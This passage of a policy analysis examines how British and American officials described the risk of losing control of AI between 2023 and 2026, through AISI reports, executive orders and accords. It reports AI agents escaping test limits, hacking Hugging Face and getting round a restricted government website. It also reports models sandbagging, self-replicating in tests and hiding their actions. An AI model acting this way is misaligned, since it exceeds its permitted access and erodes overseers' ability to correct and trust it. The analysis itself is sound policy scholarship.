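They can see more of AISI's work. Its control team designs and tests procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for people to audit. Its alignment team funds research into ways of rewarding the behaviour developers want. A central difficulty is finding methods that need little or no human oversight, because people can't check everything as systems grow.

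Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's warning in a question about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords scheduled the question for debate in January 2026. Ministers now had to respond to a warning from the head of their own security service, which is harder to dismiss than one from a campaign group.

### Test results, a study and a missing bill

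Ministers spoke more cautiously than McCallum. Two months after his speech, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that "many experts" took loss of control seriously. He added that the subject "warrants close attention". That was the government's own judgement, but a department could say the same about almost anything within its remit.

The next day, 18 December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI wrote that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". In simplified tests of self-replication, the tasks involved in copying a model onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test, when researchers prompted them to. But AISI had no evidence of models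 spontaneously trying to self-replicate or sandbag, and it warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

These results are evidence of growing capability, but not of a disposition to use it. In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan did not stress the rise to 60%, as a worried minister might have, or the finding that no model had tried it unprompted, as a relaxed one might have. He praised the report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of official thinking, so that Britain could gain AI's benefits while keeping trust and safety in view.

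The government had also asked for advice on what to do if control failed. It commissioned a study of emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents from the research organisation RAND, which published it in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that:

- governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it
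- developers prepare procedures for raising the alarm and for containing a system quickly
- governments consider mandatory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers

A study like this costs little compared with an institute. But a government worried only about criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to order it, so the study is better evidence of belief in loss-of-control risk than AISI's total budget is.

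Ministers seem to have been slower to act on the advice than to ask for it. More than a year later, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, was still asking Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, letter of 4 September 2026).

Labour's promised law on the most powerful models was also repeatedly delayed. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the manifesto commitment. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing and would consult on legislation. In March a minister was "continuing to refine" the proposals, and in June the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. In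 December the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of "a big all-encompassing bill". By then the government had still not published any legislation. In 2026 Ritchie was still calling for the law in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, and wanted a government led by Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, to deliver it.

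The lack of a bill doesn't show that ministers had stopped believing in the danger. They may have struggled to agree on what to regulate, or been reluctant to put off American companies. But a legal duty on developers would have been the clearest costly signal available to them, and they had already promised it to voters.

In the first half of 2026, official alarm was mostly about the misuse of AI by attackers. In April, Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders that AI models were starting to do work that had previously required a small number of highly skilled criminals (*AI cyber threats*, 2026). According to Ritchie, the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

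### The incidents of 2026

In two incidents that year, AI agents entered outside systems without permission. Onwurah's letter describes how, in July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

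The other case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines reached a government website that restricted its access. "So it found another way in," Narayan said later, as quoted in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. The task was harmless, and nobody had told the agent to get round the restriction. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise.

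Neither incident meets the strict definition in Bengio's 2026 report, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. They are better evidence of how AI systems tend to behave. They don't contradict AISI's December report, which found no evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging or copying themselves, because breaking into a website is a different behaviour. But they do undermine a reassuring conclusion readers could have drawn from it, that models misbehave only when researchers push them to. In August Eastern Eye reported that AI systems in recent AISI tests had also attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being told to.

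The government's language didn't harden immediately. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and two heads of international organisations to call for a treaty on superintelligence. He argued that governments had to step in whether people were facing the end of humanity or "marketing hype". A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain was a world leader in AI security and had the best-funded institute of its kind.

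That institute depended on companies for access to their models. On 25 September, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' latest systems. But in October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called this a reversal of a White House ban, which Narayan had lobbied against.

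Narayan made that announcement in his first speech since his job rose to Cabinet level. He described the incident with the Australian website and said that it "should concern us" and "concerns me". He called a breach of Britain's own cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable". He said that Britain was entering "the age of superintelligence" and that people had to build machines "that leave us human beings in charge".

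"It concerns me" is a much stronger statement than "taken seriously by many experts", the line he had used ten months earlier. But he predicted only a breach of cyber defences, which a criminal, a foreign state or a stray AI agent could cause, and he gave no odds on losing control of superintelligent machines. His policy also focused mainly on protecting the victims of such a breach. Ministers would explore ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better defend hospitals and utilities.

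### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026, Burnham gave evidence for the first time to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. One of them, Liam Byrne, asked about companies that were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which he said created "a new risk of loss of control". Burnham replied that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. He then read from a letter he had received the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

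AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter is four pages long, and the government published it that afternoon on a page credited to the prime minister's office (AI Security Institute, 2026). The speed suggests that the directors expected the public to read it. The letter therefore doesn't show what officials say in private, but two named people wrote it without having to negotiate with another government.

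Their central sentence begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development continued "on the current course", and that this could have "potentially significant consequences for harm".

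The sentence contains several kinds of hedge. "Highly uncertain" expresses low confidence, much like the low rating an intelligence analyst attaches to a judgement. "On the current course" makes the claim conditional, so it could prove false because people changed course. "Could" leaves the probability open. Read literally, the sentence shows only that the directors thought the outcome was possible, and people who put its chance at 5% or 60% could both have signed.

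De Zoete and Burnikell nevertheless took responsibility for the claim, and would themselves have been wrong if it had turned out to be false. In 2023, by contrast, the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat but left the estimate of its likelihood to "many experts". An official who only reports experts' opinion has made no mistake if the experts turn out to be wrong.

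AISI's directors wrote only of "potentially significant" consequences, whereas Kyle had called a loss of control catastrophic and the governments at Bletchley had used the same word for the harm AI might cause. The firmer ownership came with a milder description of the outcome, so the two letters and speeches don't fit on a single scale from calm to alarmed. The directors also described a gap between capabilities and oversight, which could lead to a loss of control but isn't one yet.

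The directors' argument depended on recursive self-improvement. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the evidence:

- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.
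- AI made a substantial contribution to more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, but the company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output was equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.

According to the same summary, things could go wrong even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. This would be a passive loss of control inside the companies that build AI, in which no AI has to resist anyone, and it is much more plausible than a rogue superintelligence.

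AISI also worried that governments would learn too late what AI can do. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some. An institute that tests models shortly before launch could therefore have an outdated picture of AI's capabilities.

The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that much of their evidence came from the developers' internal estimates. A company that is raising money has reason to boast about how much research its models do, and the Government Office for Science had given a similar warning about industry forecasts in 2023. The directors were blunter about safety, writing that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable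 evidence" that these would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

### What Burnham added

Burnham read out the uncertainty along with the warning, but his own wording was stronger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* first reports him as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development needs little or no human involvement, then quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He went further at the hearing, telling MPs, "We're at the tipping point," according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

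Reporters also disagree about who said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes the words to AISI's letter, while WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* attributes them to Burnham. The difference matters somewhat because AISI, unlike Burnham, has tested the models.

He also balanced the warning by saying that AI could be "a major force for good", that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist. Sunak in 2023 and McCallum in 2025 balanced their warnings similarly. British officials now rarely mention loss of control without also saying that they like technology.

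The announcements that came with the warning were more concrete than those of 2023.

| Announcement | What it covers | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | opportunities and safety across government | nothing |
| £500 million in the Budget | testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, protection for schools, hospitals and councils | nothing |
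| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, which must report serious attacks within 24 hours | no duties on the models they build |
| AISI standards | monitoring of advanced models, transparency about automated research, risk management | voluntary compliance |
| Manchester Compact | four guardrails for the G20 group of large economies to agree | depends on a text that governments have yet to negotiate |

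The £500 million came on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. Downing Street did not say in its announcement how much would go to each purpose. WSOC-TV's comparison with AISI's American counterpart implies that AISI costs about $80 million a year, so most of the new money would probably go elsewhere unless AISI grew enormously. A minister who dismissed loss of control but feared hackers would still have approved the cyber defences and hospital protection, so the sum is much weaker evidence of belief in loss of control than it first appears.

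The Cabinet committee costs little money but takes up some of the prime minister's time. It also makes him personally answerable, because he can't easily blame a junior minister if the work stalls. But the committee's job is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, so its existence alone doesn't show which he cares about more.

The proposed Manchester Compact is the measure most directly about control. The first of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second would have developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly. The third would have independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. The fourth combines public benefit with keeping AI away from "bad actors". In effect, the compact puts misalignment first and misuse last, which reverses the order at Bletchley.

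So far these are the demands of one government. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027, which leaves a year for other governments to weaken the text. AISI promised to publish its proposed standards earlier, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. The American president had dismissed the need for guardrails two months before Burnham's call for a compact, so Burnham risked irritating an ally whose companies supply AISI with models. That makes his call somewhat more informative about policymakers' beliefs than Sunak's call for a joint declaration, which the Americans were ready to sign.

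### Evidence, politics or speaker

The evidence had changed. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AI agents had broken into outside systems, and companies were reporting that AI did a growing share of their research. AISI's wording became firmer over the same period, moving from a report that readers shouldn't treat as a forecast to a first-person judgement about where AI was heading.

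A change of speaker only partly explains the firmer language. Burnham had been prime minister only since July, and AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him at the time, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. But AISI and Narayan, the minister who had given Parliament the formula about experts, had also begun to speak in firmer terms, and neither was new to the subject. Narayan had been promoted, which may have freed him to speak more personally.

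Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. This admission might count in favour of his sincerity, since politicians don't often volunteer that they were slow to see something. Tom Ough of UnHerd promptly used it against him, writing that taking so long reflected poorly on him.

Politics mostly explains the timing. The summer's break-ins hadn't prompted a speech from the prime minister, but just before 30 November a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought that Downing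 Street felt a need to "show that it has a grip on the issue".

The attack helped to prompt the warning, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself beyond anyone's control. Although investigators hadn't established who was responsible, an attack carried out with AI tools is most naturally a case of misuse. A voter who heard about both subjects in one hearing could easily have concluded that AI had already begun to improve itself out of control. Burnham may have connected them because he saw both as signs of how fast AI was advancing, or because a crippled benefits system made a remote danger easier to explain.

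As a host, Burnham also had an incentive to make the subject seem important, as Sunak did before Bletchley. Robert Booth of the Guardian expected him to try to position Britain as a powerbroker. Byrne, the committee's chairman, pointed out that its report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, had set out many of the principles that Burnham adopted. Burnham knew he would face Byrne, so he had good reason to have something to announce.

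Most plausibly, the evidence changed what AISI's officials believed, and politics determined when and how forcefully the prime minister repeated their conclusion. His own belief is harder to judge. He deferred to his experts by reading out their conclusion, but he also said he would chair a Cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of his G20 agenda, which is roughly what someone who accepted the conclusion would do.

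The absence of any binding duty on developers weakens that reading. By early December 2026 the government had promised to pass a bill on cyber security, publish voluntary standards and negotiate abroad. It had not introduced the law on the most powerful models that Labour promised in 2024, although its own institute now believed that capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

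Ministers could reply that the main developers are American and that a British law would do little to restrain them. They might also fear losing AISI's access to new models, which they had only just recovered. That fear is also a reason to legislate, because a legal right to test models sold in Britain would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

Ministers also could not simply say that the industry opposed rules. In written evidence to Byrne's committee in October, Anthropic said that "governments must set the rules", and OpenAI said that democratic governments should determine the safeguards. A bill might still have met resistance, because companies often support regulation in general but fight specific clauses that would cost them money. But on the day Burnham gave evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company would delay the next stage of its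 latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, although no British law required it to.

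## United States security directives and White House statements, 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could do more than the British government to slow or supervise them. The main American texts on AI risk are orders from presidents to their own officials. Like the British risk papers, they needed no other government's approval, but unlike those papers, they required officials to act. Presidents expect voters, companies and rivals to read their orders, so the wording reflects those audiences as well as what an administration took seriously.

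### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of how a model might do this:

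- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by enabling powerful cyber-attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is close to what British officials had described as active loss of control. The declaration that the United States accepted at Bletchley that week used the much less explicit phrase "unintended issues of control," so at least one signatory had described the danger more plainly at home.

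The more natural reading of the third example is that the model itself deceives its overseers, because it would be odd to write "human control" if only humans were trying to escape it. But Biden did not specify who would evade that control. The first two examples concern people who use AI to cause harm, and the third could also cover a fraudster who uses a model to hide from regulators.

Biden defined such a model without claiming that one existed or giving any odds that one would. In the opening sections of the order, where he explained why he was acting, he listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, but not AI that evades control.

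The definition carried a legal duty. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing these models. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how they protected both, and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

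The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials set the threshold a thousand times lower for biology, where they had a specific misuse in mind, but did not lower it for models that might be good at evading oversight.

The request for information about self-replication is modest evidence that officials took loss of control seriously, because an administration that cared only about terrorists and hackers would have had little reason to ask. The evidence is only modest because the request was easy to add. Companies had to report the self-replication tests they had run, but the interim rule didn't require them to run any, and no result would have obliged them to stop.

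Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The revocation covered the whole order, including the parts on civil rights, privacy and workers, so it reveals little about his view of the clause on evading control. It does show how weakly an executive order binds the government, because Trump could remove the duty without a vote in Congress, just as Biden had imposed it.

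### The memorandum of October 2024

In his last months in office, Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the American AI Safety Institute more detailed instructions on testing. It was to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it was to test at least two models for their ability to:

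- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

The last item is close to recursive self-improvement, which British officials made central to their warning two years later. The third is harder to interpret. "Malicious" usually implies that somebody means harm, so it could describe an AI agent that carries out a criminal's plan without further help. It could also describe a model that does harm on its own initiative.

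Autonomy had a place on the institute's list, but the other dangers received much more attention elsewhere in the memorandum.

| Danger | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency to build the capability within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy to seek the capability within 120 days |
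| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | roadmap within 210 days, pilot project within 270 |
| System autonomy | AI Safety Institute | no programme in the public text |

Biden also told the institute to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities. He listed biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber operations as subjects, but not autonomy.

The need for secrecy may explain some of this. Only a few agencies have the secret knowledge needed to test whether a model can help someone build a bomb. A civilian institute could openly test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because that requires no such knowledge. But officials didn't need secret knowledge to write guidance on autonomy either, and its absence suggests that they gave the subject lower priority or didn't yet know what to recommend.

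The phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear in the public text. Biden did write that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections, and he included the "unintended behavior of AI models" in his definition of AI safety. He also adopted the definitions from his 2023 order, so the clause on evading human control still applied wherever the memorandum mentioned dual-use foundation models. A reader who hadn't looked up the earlier order would not have known that it was there. (The memorandum has a classified annex, which Biden described as dealing with adversaries' use of AI, among other sensitive issues.)

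In the memorandum, Biden was more openly worried about "losing ground to strategic competitors". He argued that if the government didn't adopt AI quickly enough, the United States would lose its technological lead, which would damage its security and erode human rights worldwide. He was thus concerned about autonomous AI but also wanted to build AI faster than anyone else.

The deadline for testing two models was 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office. He had relied on voluntary cooperation and on his successor sharing his priorities, but he could not guarantee either.

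### Control as a research problem

The Trump administration set out its own approach in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, a sentence reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

The plan nonetheless has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". In it, officials stated without qualification that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Trump's officials concluded that this unpredictability made it difficult to use AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake, whereas the governments at Bletchley had concluded from almost the same premise that the risks urgently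 needed study.

The proposed remedy was research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, would launch a programme on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to attack. Other agencies would organise a hackathon to test systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Researchers who fear a rogue AI want much of the same work, but so does a general who only wants a reliable targeting system. The section doesn't describe an AI system resisting its operators.

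The plan also came close to recommending the handover of work that the British papers had treated as a route to passive loss of control. It called for the Defense Department to identify tasks that AI could take over and, once it had automated one successfully, to "permanently transition" that work to AI as quickly as practicable. Officials may have been thinking of routine paperwork, where a permanent switch is mostly harmless. But they did not limit the recommendation to such work or discuss keeping enough trained people to reverse the switch.

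The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 also emphasized rivals. It presented AI mainly as a field of competition with China and a tool for hostile states and criminals, and did not list an AI system escaping human control as a separate threat. As with the British security assessment of 2023, the omission is weak evidence, because the document covers foreign threats, not accidents at American companies.

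Congress looked further ahead in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The act requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's subjects include the possible development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and how the department should govern it. Legislators who thought such systems were impossible would have had little reason to ask for this work. Still, a study committee commits Congress to little, and a legislator who wanted AI weapons sooner would also have voted for it.

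### What "controllable" means in the June 2026 directives

Trump issued two directives in June 2026. The first, Executive Order 14409, deals mostly with cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. Officials were to use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualified.

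Biden's definition covered models that were dangerous because of weapons, hacking or the evasion of control. Under Trump's order, only hacking counts. A model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but poor at breaking into computers wouldn't qualify. The tests might still catch many models that someone worried about loss of control would want to examine, because hacking skills would help an AI system escape. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

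Three days later, Trump issued the second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum, including its instruction to test for system autonomy. He also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

He defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Together they are nearly the opposite of a loss of control. A system that lacks steerability may be misaligned, and if it also lacks controllability, nobody can correct it. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on both.

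This is the most direct treatment of the problem in any of Trump's texts, and it contains none of the usual hedges. They were unnecessary because a requirement that AI be controllable, like a requirement that lorries have brakes, isn't a claim about how likely a loss of control is.

The rest of the memorandum shows that Trump also had another kind of control in mind. He wanted contracts to ensure that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. He told agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. The fear is that a supplier will switch off a working system, which is almost the opposite of the fear that nobody will be able to switch a system off. The two concerns could conflict. If a developer discovered after delivery that its model was deceiving its users, it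 couldn't disable the model on its own authority and would have to persuade the government to act.

The definition of an AI incident response has a related gap. It covers detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including "technical malfunctions" and attacks. An AI agent that broke into another organisation's computers to finish a task might show no drop in performance. Officials could stretch "technical malfunctions" to cover such a case, but they evidently wrote the definition with broken or compromised systems in mind.

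### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
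2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

The signatories described failures of control without using that term. In the line about hacking, the model does something its developer didn't intend, with no criminal or foreign spy involved. The diplomats at Bletchley had avoided suggesting that an AI system might act by itself.

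Mascellino connects the line's wording to disclosures that summer and autumn by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all reported cases of their models reaching beyond test environments. Trump and the executives were therefore responding to something that had already happened. They didn't have to agree on whether a much more capable model might one day escape for good, and the wording doesn't commit them to any view on it.

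The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The signatories said only that turning the measures into law might make sense over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023, and points out that many developers already had internal safety teams.

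Some of the promises would still burden companies that kept them. An outside auditor can embarrass a company, and a board committee warned in writing can't easily claim ignorance in court. But Trump gave up no money, power or freedom of action by signing, so the accord is stronger evidence of the executives' beliefs than of his. Even for the executives the evidence is limited, because one who expected the government or a state legislature to impose audits might have preferred to promise them first.

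The accord was also negotiated. Seven people with different interests had to accept it, and the companies had reason to prefer familiar measures. The word "alignment" might have come from an AI company's safety team rather than from anyone in the White House. We can't tell who drafted the accord, so it is risky to treat the word as evidence of what the president's advisers believed.

### "No brakes"

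But that month Trump responded to calls for AI guardrails by saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Three days before signing the accord, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

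By guardrails, he probably meant laws. Taken literally, the first remark contradicts the accord, because internal controls, auditors and board committees are also guardrails. If he meant laws, he consistently held that companies should police themselves and the president should step in if they fail.

He had some reason to think a president could. According to the Congressional Research Service, his administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This restricted a leading American company during the race that officials said they had to win, so it is much better evidence of what they believed than a speech would be. It suggests they believed AI could help people carry out serious cyber-attacks.

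A strong president is a less convincing safeguard against loss of control. He can order a company to switch off a model, but that works only if someone has noticed that the model is misbehaving and the company can still switch it off. If an AI system concealed its behaviour, the president's intelligence would make no difference. So the remark suggests that Trump was thinking about who should have authority over AI companies and hadn't considered, or didn't accept, that the companies might lose control of their own systems.

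A single capitalised phrase is weak evidence of what Trump believes. He said it while rejecting regulation, and a politician doing that has an obvious reason to make the danger sound manageable. The remark about brakes is even weaker evidence of disbelief, because people who see a danger may keep going if they think stopping is worse.

### A new word without a definition

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as far as the law permits. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, and many warnings about loss of control concern such systems. If Trump meant the term in this sense, he would be making the alarming claim that such systems already exist.

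The White House said it wanted a term that captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, according to Crowell & Moring. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the change part of an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. The new term is therefore not evidence of whether Trump expects AI to surpass people. It also makes later documents harder to interpret, because an American official who warns about "super intelligence" may mean a hypothetical machine smarter than humanity or a chatbot that writes phishing emails.

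The order called for draft legislative language defining the term within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. No definition appears to have been published by early December. After the November midterm elections, The Straits Times reported Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but the report mentions no agreed meaning. Companies might therefore have to use the term in official filings before the government decides what it covers.

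### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an interagency body, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring name senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office alongside him. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The body has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

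Its mandate mixes the same aims as the earlier texts. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* also quotes a responsibility to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". "SI-enabled" most naturally describes threats from people who use AI, such as hackers or terrorists. The phrase would cover an AI system acting on its own only if officials read it broadly.

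Trump's list of groups for the Force to consult includes consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but doesn't mention scientists. The members can still talk to scientists, and AI companies employ many of the relevant ones. But the United States had declined to support the latest International AI Safety Report, which British ministers could cite. An American official who wanted to defer to scientific uncertainty would have had to find another source, and the president didn't direct the Force to one.

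The Justice Department set up a related task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as wanting to ensure that AI technologies "are not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The department's announcement also refers to "malicious SI actors", and its examples are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so the phrase means people rather than machines. This focus is unsurprising because prosecutors deal with people who commit crimes, and it leaves open whether Clayton's group will cover anything else.

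Clayton's report will be more informative than the announcements. If he treats AI systems evading their developers as a separate risk and states how likely he thinks it is, he will go further than any American text discussed here. If he covers only misuse, the omission will mean more than the intelligence agencies' silence in 2025 did, because his report is about AI risks in general and the 2026 break-ins will have been public for months.

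### Disbelief, rivalry or engineering

Trump's officials may not believe that people could lose control of AI. This would explain why his June order selects models only for their cyber capabilities, why officials talk mostly about bad actors, and why the president rejects guardrails. It fits less well with the memorandum he signed three days after that order, which defines steerability and makes research on it a priority. The officials who wrote those passages must have believed that AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong objectives. But they may still have thought that people would always be able to correct the error, and so that a catastrophic loss of control would not happen.

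Another explanation is that some officials believe in the danger but fear China more. Such an official could rationally oppose slowing down. Suppose, using invented figures, that she puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% if American companies race and 1% if they slow down. She thinks slowing down would also raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 40%. If she rates the harm of losing control at 100 units and the harm of a Chinese lead at 10, racing has an expected harm of 4 units (2 from losing control and 2 from China). Slowing down has an expected harm of 5 (1 and 4), so she favors racing.

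She would change her mind if she thought losing control was more than twenty times as bad as a Chinese lead. Two officials who agree on the probability of losing control can therefore support opposite policies, so "no brakes" is poor evidence of how likely a speaker thinks it is. The calculation also assumes that China wouldn't slow down if America did. An official who doubted this would have reason to negotiate, and in September 2026 the United States did agree to a dialogue on AI with China.

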